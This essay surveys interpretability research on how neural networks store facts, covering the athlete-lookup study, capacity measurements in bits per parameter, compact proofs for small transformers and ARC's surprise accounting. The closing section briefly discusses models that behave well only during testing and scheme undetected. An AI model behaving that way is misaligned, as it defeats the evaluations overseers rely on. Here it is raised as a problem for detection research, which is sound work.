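The argument depends on excluding one kind of macrofeature. Many athletes share the property "plays basketball", which predicts the answer perfectly because it is the answer. Google DeepMind excludes it because the network doesn't have this information until after the lookup. That is reasonable if the lookup happens all at once, but in Pythia it takes several layers, and the sport becomes easier to read over the course of them. The intermediate states therefore contain a partial answer that people can recognise, as with the baseball neuron. But knowing where the answer builds up doesn't explain how the layers compute it from the name.

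A single microfeature can also be recognisable. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* describes an idealised network with a "Michael Jordan" feature, whose connections to the output features encode the facts about him. Every step in that network is readable, but it needs a separate feature for each person, so describing it fully still means writing out the table.

The more serious gap in the argument is that a state can have a clear role without a recognisable meaning. In hash and lookup, the code for a name represents only the name, but "the early layers give similar names unrelated codes" would still be an informative description of what those layers do.

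Google DeepMind acknowledges that other styles of explanation are possible and gives the example of bagging, which combines many weak classifiers. Each neuron might be only slightly better than chance at identifying a sport, while their sum gives the right answer. Suppose that 101 neurons each tell baseball players from other athletes correctly 60 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 98 per cent of the time. The argument from microfeatures does not rule out such an account, which would predict, without naming any athletes, that removing one neuron makes little difference and that removing many makes accuracy decline gradually.

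The researchers reply that they don't know how to search through such hypotheses efficiently. Whenever they refuted one, several similar ones remained, and these were often harder to test. They also doubt that confirming a hypothesis would be much use. Even if they showed that the lookup resembles bagging, it is unclear what anyone could do with that knowledge when the intermediate states have no meaning.

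Their experience with hash and lookup suggests that the search is indeed difficult. The doubt about usefulness is less convincing, because the error rate of an associative memory and the side effects of editing it follow from how it is organised. One researcher who works on toy models also notes that much of what a language model's weights contain may be memorised text, so knowing what stored facts typically look like could help people tell the weights that hold facts from those that do something else.

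Neel Nanda, who led the *Fact Finding* project, later judged its results fairly negative. He still thought it was worth trying, but concluded that researchers should pursue other approaches, such as transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using more interpretable features. He has seen little work that builds on the project, which also made him less optimistic about ambitious reverse engineering.

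How much the failure shows about lookups in general is debatable. The team acknowledge that 1,500 facts are few for 50,000 neurons, which leaves room for many explanations. But they also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, where they knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked, and found these no easier to interpret. This supports their view more strongly, because random labels contain no hidden regularities. They left the small-network experiments out of the series because the results were all negative.

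Later work better supports using neurons as units of explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for extracting features from a network's activations. A circuit with fewer neurons is easier to trace, but its sparsity doesn't make those neurons meaningful if the task is pure lookup.

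### Lookup tables small enough to explain

Toy models show that people can explain how at least some lookups are organised. In *Computation in Superposition*, a network has to recognise the names of eight famous athletes, accepting Peyton Manning but rejecting Peyton Ruth, for example. The researchers first built a network by hand that in effect assigns each athlete's three-digit binary code to both their first name and surname. Three neurons each check one position for a 1, and another three do the same for a 0. A neuron outputs 1 only if both names have the digit it checks for.

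The first and last names of a correct pair agree in all three positions and activate three neurons, while a mismatched pair activates at most two. The network adds up the outputs, subtracts 2.5 and accepts the name if the result is positive. Peyton Manning scores 0.5 and Peyton Ruth −0.5. For 64 athletes, six digits and 12 neurons are enough.

Each of these neurons responds to an arbitrary half of the athletes, so it is no more meaningful than the argument from microfeatures implies. Yet "check whether the two codes match" explains the whole network, and this explanation is the same length for 64 athletes as for eight. It also predicts that the mismatched names closest to being accepted are those whose codes differ in one digit, although identifying those names requires the codes.

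When the researchers trained a six-neuron network on the same task, it only partly used this method. Other neurons worked in pairs, using a method the researchers hadn't expected. For example, "Babe" might have a score of 1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" has 2 and "Manning" −2. Correct names add up to zero, but Peyton Ruth adds up to 1. One neuron in the pair activates when the total is positive and the other when it is negative, and either activation counts against the name.

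Two neurons can recognise any number of athletes this way, provided that no two share a first name or a surname. The method still stores the entries, because each athlete needs a different score, and a longer list therefore requires more precise numbers. It also discards the athlete's identity, so a later layer could detect that Babe Ruth is a real name but could not determine which sport he played.

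*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, from April 2025, deals with a table that is random by construction. The table has m rows and m columns, with a 0 or a 1 in each cell, and the network has to return the right digit for any row and column. In the simplest version, each neuron fills in a restricted pattern of cells, and the patterns add up to the table. Two neurons are enough for this one:

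```
1 1 1     1 0 1     0 1 0
0 1 0  =  0 0 0  +  0 1 0
1 0 1     1 0 1     0 0 0
```

One neuron responds when the row and the column are each the first or third. The other responds to the first two rows of the second column. This is again a sum of tables, but each neuron's table must take a particular form. An arbitrary table takes m² numbers to specify, while a neuron's table takes only about 2m. We can learn something about how the network stores the digits from this constraint, but not from the unrestricted sum of microfeatures.

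Trained versions are messier, with fractional values and neurons that subtract as well as add. They stored about 2 bits per parameter, while the researcher's best design stored 1.58, so the explanation is incomplete. *Memory 2* (Liu, 2026) found a capacity of about 2.4 bits per parameter in a two-layer MLP and left the reason for that number open.

Other researchers have tried to construct larger fact stores without gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) showed that a transformer can use a constructed MLP for recall. The transformer scored over 99 per cent on a test of whether it was using the facts in the MLP rather than memorising them in its attention weights. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) gives a simple recipe for MLPs whose capacity is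 within a factor of six to ten of that of trained MLPs. If the input vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the number of parameters these MLPs need to store F facts grows in proportion to F log F, which is optimal.

Even if a constructed network stores as many facts as a trained one, it may work differently and so not explain what training produces. Another group wrote weights by hand for a network that memorises random labels for pairs of tokens. At 90 per cent accuracy, it held about a tenth as many facts as a trained network. It identifies each label by the neurons that are inactive, whereas the trained networks seem to use patterns of active neurons.

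In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that memorises random pairings of subjects and attributes. They proved that the vector for each subject can hold a sum of the vectors for all its attributes, from which a small MLP selects the one that fits the relation in question. Networks trained by gradient descent had the predicted structure.

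Although the facts are random, these intermediate states are easy to interpret because the subject's vector already contains the answers. The difficult part of the athlete task, combining two names that other people share, doesn't arise when each subject has its own vector.

### Rules of thumb

Few real tasks are as patternless as a random table, but reproducing canary strings comes close. These are arbitrary identifiers that the makers of a test include so that developers can keep the test out of training data. Language models can often repeat them, even though the rest of a string doesn't help to predict the next character.

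Many other lookups are what Google DeepMind calls memorisation with rules of thumb. English nouns usually form the plural by adding "s", but that rule doesn't produce "children", so a network that gets every plural right must combine the rule with a list of exceptions. The rule relies on macrofeatures, which researchers can reasonably hope to find in the network's intermediate states. The exceptions are still a pure lookup, so the original argument applies to them. They also differ from uncertain cases. A network that gave "childs" a high probability because most nouns take "s" would be wrong about that noun, even though it had learned the general pattern correctly.

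One fact can also help to predict another. Google DeepMind gives the example of points that each have a colour and a shape. Neither is predictable alone, but blue points are nearly always circles and red points are nearly always crosses. If half the points are blue and this pattern holds 95 per cent of the time, someone who knows a point's colour needs only about 0.29 bits on average to specify its shape, rather than 1 bit. Facts about athletes are similar, since anyone who knows that a player is with the Lakers also knows the player's sport.

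This is why so many real facts belong in the middle category. A language model can use the sort of clue that people use to guess an answer in a quiz. An athlete's name may suggest where he comes from, and the popularity of a sport varies from place to place. Classifiers reached 50 per cent accuracy from the summed name vectors, which gives a rough idea of how far such clues go in this case. The five layers reached 86 per cent on their filtered set, so a good deal of the task is still memorisation.

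A network might also find shortcuts that aren't rules. One reader of *Fact Finding* suggested that networks could store some facts through others, as people do with mnemonics. In base64, a way of writing data as text, the code "VA==" stands for the letter T. Someone learning the codes might notice that VA followed by T spells VAT, the abbreviation for value added tax, and remember T through the tax. The coincidence doesn't help with any other code, so the task still counts as pure memorisation, but the intermediate step, VAT, has a meaning.

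The argument from microfeatures assumes that a network doesn't need such steps, but training might produce them anyway. Nobody seems to have tested the suggestion. If it is right, explaining how a network gets from "VA==" to T would require knowing that it has also stored a fact about tax.

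## The view that a full explanation is about as long as the network

If explaining a pure lookup means listing its entries, a full explanation of a language model has to contain all of those lists, along with everything else the model has learned. In a 2024 reply to a research agenda for breaking networks down into short descriptions with sparse parts, one researcher argued that a full explanation of a network's behaviour probably can't be much shorter than the network itself. By this estimate, explaining a 10-terabyte model would take a manual of about 10 terabytes, as long as 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*.

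The researcher conceded that human concepts might make the manual a hundred times shorter, and that a program could write the relevant pages only when someone asked for them. The agenda's author replied that AI systems could do most of the work, and that how accurate the explanation needs to be depends on its use. The researcher agreed that AI systems would probably have to do much of the work, but still wanted people to acknowledge that a description can be sparse, and short relative to what it describes, yet still be enormous.

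The weights, together with instructions for running them, predict every output, so the manual need not be much longer than the network. It is harder to show that the manual can't be much shorter. Another participant in the discussion thought that the shortest program that performs as well as a given network is probably far shorter than the network and looks nothing like one. But nobody knows how to search for such programs, which is why people train networks, and there is no obvious reason why interpretability tools would find them. Giving up some accuracy would allow a shorter manual, but it would also allow a smaller network trained on the same data, and that network would be no easier to understand. The claim is therefore a judgement about the descriptions people are likely to find, rather than a proof like the counting argument for random tables.

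The agenda relied on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at a time. This shortens the description of what happens on any one input. However, the dictionary adds to the total length of the description, and the network predicts text less well when it runs on the rewritten activations. With a large enough dictionary, every input could have its own feature. The description of each input would then be as short as possible, but the dictionary would be a lookup table for the entire data set.

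### What the last two per cent contains

An explanation could be much shorter if it left out unimportant details. Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues debate how much it could leave out in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023). They score an explanation by writing it as code, substituting the code for part of the network and measuring how much of the performance remains. For a whole model, zero per cent could be the performance of a baseline that uses only word frequencies, and 100 per cent is the performance of the original model. For example, if the baseline has a loss of 7 and the model has a loss of 2, an explanation with a loss of 2.1 scores 98 per cent.

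Sceptics argue that high scores on this scale mean little, because GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, already gets most of the way to GPT-4. Greenblatt roughly estimates, though he says he should double-check, that losing 2 per cent of the performance would reduce GPT-4 to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation that scored 90 per cent might therefore cover only abilities that weaker models also have and that worry nobody, and leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more capable.

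Explanations of single components scored well below 90 per cent at the time. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The participants guessed that this rule accounts for 10 to 20 per cent of what those heads contribute. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat words from earlier in the text. That description accounted for 77 per cent of the head's effect, but a more specific description accounted for only 30 to 40 per cent.

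Nanda finds the point about GPT-3.5 compelling, but he doubts that GPT-4 is 1 per cent better everywhere. It may instead be right in a few crucial places where GPT-3.5 is wrong, and much of the difference that matters for safety may lie there. He cites a study in which larger models differed from smaller ones mainly by predicting more tokens almost perfectly, though those models were much smaller than GPT-3.5.

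If Nanda is right, researchers could concentrate on tasks that only the stronger model does well. If GPT-4 solved 50 per cent of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent, an explanation that solved 40 per cent would have to include much of what GPT-4 adds. The sceptics worry that even one such task involves so much of the network that reaching 40 per cent would be about as hard as reaching 98 per cent on ordinary text.

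Larger models differ from smaller ones partly because they store more facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 language models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, choosing questions whose answers a model can't work out. The share of correct answers rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models recalled no more facts than older ones of the same size, even though small new models now match large old ones on reasoning tests. The relation with size probably looks somewhat neater than it is, because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right.

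The last 2 per cent therefore probably includes many obscure facts, such as the year a provincial museum opened. Leaving these out would lower an explanation's score without making it less useful for safety. This supports Nanda's reply, but it also shows a problem with the score. Because the score is an average over all text, an explanation that omits trivia can get the same score as one that omits something dangerous.

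### How many facts fit in the weights

Researchers have measured how many facts a network can hold by training it on invented facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. The biographies also gave the city where the person worked, but the employer determined this, so it added no information. Including a random choice of pronoun, each biography contained about 47.6 bits.

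Recording which 10 million of the 160 million possible names were in use takes about 4 more bits per person. The whole data set of 10 million people then comes to about 516 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li used the probabilities a model gave to the correct names and attributes to measure how much it had learned. A model that gives the right university a probability of 1/2 is missing one bit of that fact, and one that gives it a probability of 1 is missing nothing. They ignored the words around the facts because predicting a phrase like "she received mentorship from" isn't knowledge about anyone. The facts had to be random because someone could build any particular data set into the network's design, and the network would then need no trained parameters. A code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data for the same reason.

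Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times could store about 2 bits per parameter. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. Networks with at least one parameter for every 1.8 bits of data learned nearly all of it, so 10 million biographies would need about 290 million parameters. Capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter when networks were trained on each fact only 100 times.

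Removing all the MLP layers left capacity almost unchanged after 1,000 exposures, but reduced it by a factor of more than 1.5 after 100. Attention layers can evidently store facts too, as Geva and colleagues found for some attention heads in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with no structure at all. They trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Every token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. A token that the model predicts with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to write down with the model's help, and the bits memorised are the difference:

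bits memorised = bits in the data − bits needed to write the data using the model

The models memorised small data sets completely. As the data grew, the total amount they memorised levelled off at a limit that rose with the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues put this limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models that used 16 bits for each parameter averaged 3.51, and those that used 32 averaged 3.83, so doubling the precision added only 9 per cent to the capacity.

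The figure depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar test with random labels, in which capacity grew by only about 0.78 bits per extra parameter. But in all of these experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and each parameter added far fewer bits of capacity than were used to store it.

### What this means for the 10-terabyte manual

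A 10-terabyte model in which each parameter takes up 16 bits has 5 trillion parameters. It could store 1.25 terabytes of facts at 2 bits per parameter, or 2.25 terabytes at 3.6 bits. The facts would take up between an eighth and just under a quarter of the file, as much as 1.25 to 2.25 million copies of *Moby-Dick*. These figures assume that the same rates apply to a model 10,000 times as large as the largest that Allen-Zhu and Li trained for 1,000 exposures.

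The rest of the file may not be mechanism. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding a trained model's parameters from 16 bits to 8 barely affected how much it knew. At 8 bits, the same model would fit in 5 terabytes, and its 1.25 terabytes of facts would make up a quarter of the file instead of an eighth. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. File size is therefore only a rough guide to how much there is to explain, and an estimate based on it could easily be off by a factor of two.

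A more serious limitation is that these experiments measure how much a network can hold, not how much any real model does hold. The experimental networks had only random data to learn, whereas a real language model also has to learn grammar, reasoning and programming with the same parameters. A real model also isn't trained on every fact 1,000 times.

How much a network can store also depends on the rest of its training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the network's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each of those facts appeared 100 times in training. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, like the site name at the start of a web page, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

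A model can be trained on far more real text than it can memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise only 3.6 gigabytes. When they trained their own models on web pages, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. With more data, the models memorised less of each passage and learned more of the patterns that passages share. On the largest data sets, they could complete passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen. However, Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from the data, so this may not apply to a fact that appears on thousands of web pages.

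Another way to estimate the contents is to start from the facts that exist. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That is 1.75 gigabytes, or about 0.14 per cent of what the 10-terabyte model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. But Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters, which is a fifth of the model. These estimates are too far apart to establish how much of a real model consists of stored facts. Still, the capacity measurements suggest that the manual would be long even without the entries, unless most of the remaining file is unnecessary precision.

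### Measuring against the trace

Some researchers think an explanation's length shouldn't be judged against the size of the network. One of the people behind a 2024 study of proofs about networks argues for comparing it with the trace of the network on all its training data, a record of every calculation the network performs on every example. The weights alone don't explain why a network predicts text well. The trace shows why, but it is absurdly long, and on this view understanding the network means compressing the trace.

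The same researcher applies this to the 17th-century scholar and the Toyota Corolla. If the scholar understood that a spark plug makes sparks and that burning fuel expands, a frame-by-frame description of every moving part would eventually convince him that the car can move by itself, as long as he could hold the whole description in his head. People already understand the basic steps of a neural network, which are additions and multiplications.

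The trace is far longer than the network. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so running a model with 5 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A 10-terabyte manual would be much shorter than a record of all these operations.

Changing the standard doesn't remove the need for the entries, though. To explain why a network gives the right sport for all 1,500 athletes, one has to list the right sports, and that list alone takes 2,377 bits. A task with a rule needs no such list, because one can state the right answer for every input in a sentence.

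### Proofs about a very small transformer

Finding the largest of four numbers is a task of this kind. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to do it with whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

The networks had learned a simple method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. The largest number usually dominates unless others are very close to it.

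Gross and colleagues then used this explanation to prove that each network achieves at least a certain accuracy. Each proof combines a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the weights with a mathematical argument that the program never overestimates the true accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the number of operations the program performs. A program that performs no operations proves only that the accuracy is at least zero. At the other extreme, running the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs gives the exact accuracy, but takes far longer than any other method they tried.

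They tested 102 ways of doing better. One splits the network into the part that directs attention and the part that copies, so that only lists with at most three different numbers need checking. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so they call this the cubic proof. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number. They assume the worst about all numbers well below the maximum at once, instead of checking each one.

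| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without separating averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than checking every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points. The last row leaves out a trick for adding up errors. When two errors depend on the same number, adding the worst case of each can greatly overestimate the total error, because the two worst cases may require different values of that number. Separating the average of one error from its variation avoids much of this problem and doubles the guarantee, with little change in the length of the proof.

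Shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the network. Among proofs that used the same simplified account of attention, the guarantee also tended to be better when the account fit the network more closely. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation without relying on whether it sounds convincing.

These results support the trace as a standard more than they support the hope for short manuals. Each network has only 8,320 parameters, so even a proof with 2 million operations takes about 250 operations per parameter. Operations and bits are different units, but the proofs are not short compared with the network, although they are short compared with running it on every input. The experiment also used a task with a one-sentence rule, and its networks lacked MLP layers, where many researchers expect most facts to be stored.

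### Errors without structure

The shortest proofs failed mainly because they had to allow for small errors adding up. Attention in these networks depends on the product of several matrices, and one pattern in that product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only the strongest pattern loses very little. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying them would take even less computation, and each simplification adds only a small error. But a proof must cover the case where these errors combine in the most harmful way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

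Gross and colleagues suspect that this problem is common. In many networks, small errors may just happen not to build up from layer to layer, with no short explanation why. The only way to prove that they don't build up may then be to do the full calculation.

The linear associative memory shows how this affects stored facts. With 100 random entries in 1,000 dimensions, the typical crosstalk is 0.31, which one can calculate without knowing any entry. In a proof, however, one can't assume that the entries are typical. If each of the 99 other keys overlaps with the query by 0.032 and all their values point in the same direction, the crosstalk is about 3.1, or three times the length of the stored value. Ruling this out requires checking the values, so guaranteeing that the memory works reliably may require going through every entry, even though a good estimate of its reliability doesn't.

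The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on proofs, concludes in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that guarantees of this kind are unworkable for large networks. It proposes "heuristic explanations", which assume that errors are unrelated unless someone points out a connection between them. People already reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but it's a sensible estimate as long as nobody finds a pattern. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven minimums were. However, such an estimate can be wrong if there is a pattern nobody has noticed.

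ARC also measures how good these explanations are by adding the bits of surprise in the explanation itself to the bits that remain once one has the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is 256 bits of surprise. But half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other half, and the last step outputs "true" if either half does. Pointing this out takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained.

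Listing the entries of the athlete table doesn't reduce the total, because it only moves the 2,377 bits from one part of the total to the other. ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

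## The view that incompressibility depends on what the explainer already knows

The figure of 2,377 bits for the athlete table applies to a reader who has no idea which sport each athlete plays. A baseball fan would find much of the table unsurprising. On the fourth view, stored facts are incompressible only relative to a particular explainer. An explainer with a good enough world model, meaning what it already knows or can predict about the world, might need very few bits to state most of them.

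### Description length when something is already given

The formal version of this idea is conditional description length, written K(x|y). *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts when given y as input. The length of y does not count, because the program gets y "for free" (*Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law*, 2019). The ordinary description length, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x without y.

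Suppose y is a record of 10,000 coin tosses and x is the same record with heads and tails swapped. Each is almost certainly incompressible by itself and takes about 10,000 bits, but someone who has y can produce x with one instruction, "swap heads and tails". Kolmogorov defined the amount of information in y about x as K(x) − K(x|y), a definition that *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) repeats. In this case the difference is nearly 10,000 bits.

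The counting argument still holds if y is fixed in advance. Different tables still need different descriptions, so fewer than one in a million athlete tables can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Having y helps only with the tiny fraction of tables that resemble it. A real network's table can easily be one of these, because the network learned from text about the same athletes that reference books list.

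### An almanac that is almost right

Suppose the explainer owns an almanac that gives a sport for each of the 1,500 athletes, and the network disagrees with it about 30 of them. The explainer can describe the network's table as "what the almanac has, except for these 30 names". Picking out 30 names from 1,500 takes log₂ C(1500, 30) bits, where C(1500, 30) is the number of ways to choose them. Each exception needs one more bit, to choose between the two sports that the almanac doesn't give:

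log₂ C(1500, 30) + 30 ≈ 208 + 30 = 238 bits

This is a tenth of the original length. Stating the number of exceptions takes about 11 more bits. With 150 exceptions, the description takes about 850 bits, and with 750 it takes about 2,245. With 1,000 exceptions, the almanac is no more accurate than guessing, and the saving disappears.

Knowing something about the network also helps. If the explainer knew that the 30 athletes on whom the network differs from the almanac were all among the 150 least famous, picking them out would take about 105 bits, and the total would fall to about 135.

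Someone had to compile the almanac first. *Information Distance* (2010) explains that describing two things together takes about as many bits as describing one and then adding whatever is needed to recover the other from it. The almanac takes 2,377 bits and the exceptions 238, so together they take 2,615, which is more than the network's table alone. Compiling an almanac just to explain one network would therefore waste effort, but using one makes sense if the explainer already has it or can reuse it. Ten networks with 30 exceptions each would take 23,770 bits to describe separately, but only about 4,760 if they shared one almanac. People already know a very large number of facts that can serve as an almanac, and nobody counts the years spent learning them as part of an explanation.

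The explainer also has to check that the network agrees with the almanac. Finding all 30 exceptions requires running the network on every name, although a random sample would be enough to estimate how many there are. The description is a tenth as long as the table, but producing it takes as many queries as listing every fact.

The check leaves a list of places where the network departs from the explainer's beliefs. The list doesn't show which is right, since the network may have learned a mistake, the almanac may have a misprint, or somebody may have edited the network. For many purposes, these disagreements are the entries most worth reading. But an error that the network and the almanac share never appears on the list, so an explainer with false beliefs will overlook the same errors in the network.

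The network has to answer without the almanac, so it still needs to store about 2,377 bits. A short explanation for a well-informed reader is therefore not evidence that the network stores the facts compactly.

Morris and colleagues use conditional description length to define what a model has memorised from real text. They take a reference model that approximates how text in general behaves, and ask how much the trained model adds to it:

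bits memorised = bits for the text given the reference model − bits given both models

They estimate the second quantity from whichever model gives the text the higher probability. If the reference model gives "baseball" a probability of 1/4 after George Brett's name and the trained model gives it 1/2, the lengths are 2 bits and 1 bit, so the trained model has memorised 1 bit. If the reference model gives the answer a probability near 1, the trained model has memorised almost nothing by this measure, even if it stores the fact too.

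Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. Its 31 digits would take about 103 bits to encode if they were random, but they take almost none given a reference model that can do arithmetic. This suits their aim of separating memorising a passage from learning how text works in general. It is less useful for explaining retrieval, because a calculation the network performs and a famous fact it looks up both take almost no bits given a good reference model, even though only the fact involves a lookup.

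### Manuals for people who already know a lot

The idea has also come up in online discussions among interpretability researchers. One researcher thought human concepts might shorten a 10-terabyte manual a hundredfold, which would still leave 100 gigabytes, or 100,000 copies of *Moby-Dick*. That factor is a guess, and it would be hard to reach for stored facts. To shorten the athlete table a hundredfold, the explainer would have to cut it to about 24 bits, which allows at most two exceptions among 1,500 names. Human concepts might save much more on other parts of a network, such as those that handle grammar, where one familiar word like "plural" can stand for a long description.

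The remainder might also be small because models have little room for random facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model's memory budget for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than its parameter count, because training discourages pure memorisation and structured knowledge takes up much of the remaining capacity. If so, someone who could predict all the structured knowledge would have comparatively little left to list. But the argument is meant to justify an assumption in a theoretical model, and it includes no measurements of real networks. Even if it is correct, people may not know the structured part.

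If a program wrote pages of the manual only on request, a reader who asked about Tim Duncan would get only the page on him. This would leave far less to read, though the program would still need access to all the contents. The network itself already supplies single entries on request, so an on-demand manual would improve on it only by adding something to the answer, such as how the network reached it or which related entries to look at.

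Another researcher proposes to measure simplicity in bits under a human prior. A prior is a set of probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence, and something with a prior probability of p takes log₂(1/p) bits to specify. Suppose a fan is 90 per cent sure of each athlete's sport and gives the other two sports 5 per cent each. Specifying the sport takes 0.15 bits when the fan's guess is right and 4.3 bits when it is wrong. If the fan is right nine times in ten, the average is 0.57 bits per athlete, or about 850 bits for the table, the same as for an almanac with 150 exceptions. A fan who was also right nine times in ten but claimed to be 99 per cent sure would need 0.78 bits per athlete, so overconfidence makes an explanation longer.

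The researcher imagines a model with 100 billion parameters and a loss of 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and a 300-kilobyte manual that explains how the model gets as far as 2.5 nats. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the manual is more than 600,000 times shorter than the model. But the unexplained half nat is about 0.72 bits per token, which adds up to more than the size of the manual after about 3.3 million tokens. A short manual with a slightly worse loss may therefore leave out an enormous number of entries.

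How short such manuals can be depends on how efficiently human concepts express what a network's parameters express, and they get longer wherever the network relies on something people find unnatural. In the researcher's experience, most of what the parameters do lacks fairly simple structure, though there may be short explanations that nobody has found. The researcher was replying to someone who thought that people find a great deal of such structure whenever they look closely at a network. The researcher thinks opinions on this question mostly reflect people's priors or their experience in other fields. The other participant, for example, had gone into biology expecting a hopeless mess and found much less of one.

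### Which facts an explanation may take as given

ARC's method, surprise accounting, adds the bits in an explanation to the bits of surprise left over. In its example of a circuit that always outputs "true", the total starts at 256 bits. Pointing out that the last step is an OR, which outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs, takes 1 bit and lowers the total to 107.25. Describing how the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit correspond takes 15 more bits and reduces the surprise by almost exactly as much, leaving a total of 107.17. Another 7 bits about the AND and OR gates then remove all the remaining surprise, bringing the total to 23. An explainer who stopped before this last step could have concluded that the correspondence between the halves was hardly worth mentioning.

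ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Training had to pick one athlete table from about 2^2377 possibilities, so an explainer who knows nothing beforehand is unlikely to find a better explanation than a list of 2,377 bits.

Human concepts don't help with ARC's plans, because no human needs to understand the explanation. *Competing with sampling*, which set out ARC's new direction in 2025, describes explanations, written in a formal language, that could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use them to estimate, for example, how often the network will do something catastrophic. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats finding an explanation that people can understand as a significantly higher bar than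 finding any explanation at all. ARC still has to decide what the algorithm may assume about the world.

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 thinks the plan is most likely to fail here. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason involves the 2008 election and the economic conditions of the time, and none of that history is in the network. An explanation of the network therefore has to accept the pairing as a brute fact, which ARC calls an empirical regularity. But if some facts need no explanation, someone could also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to. ARC wants to catch models that behave well only during testing, and an explanation that assumes good behavior would not catch them.

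A rule that rewards deeper explanations has a different problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but nothing that connects them. Deriving both facts from gravity seems better than listing them separately. But if ARC's method rewarded this, it could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, before it reached anything relevant to deception. Limiting the explanation to what the model itself knows would avoid this, but the former ARC researcher doubts that the limit makes sense. ARC was then working on small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and it is hard to say what such a network knows.

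Tools raise the same difficulty. A model that solves problems by running Python code succeeds partly because the Python interpreter works, but the model's weights don't contain the interpreter. ARC answered that an explanation should cover as much about the tool as the model knows. The former researcher could not see how to reconcile this with the aim of explaining the model's actual success rather than its beliefs about its success.

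One commenter replied that training already solves this allocation problem. A network doesn't have the capacity to memorise that apples fall, that pears fall and so on for every fruit, so it learns something more general, but it simply memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack". If ARC could find a measure of explanations that parallels training, it would accept as brute facts only what the network had to memorise. The former researcher answered that training succeeds because it favours whatever improves performance, whereas an explanation also has to uncover scheming that doesn't affect performance, without spending effort on countless other things that don't affect it either.

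An ARC researcher at first hoped to postpone the problem by working with inputs that have an exact mathematical definition. For example, a second network could generate the inputs from random numbers, which would make every question about the model a mathematical one. But that network would have to learn from real data, so it would itself contain the brute facts. The researcher conceded that no realistic application can avoid them.

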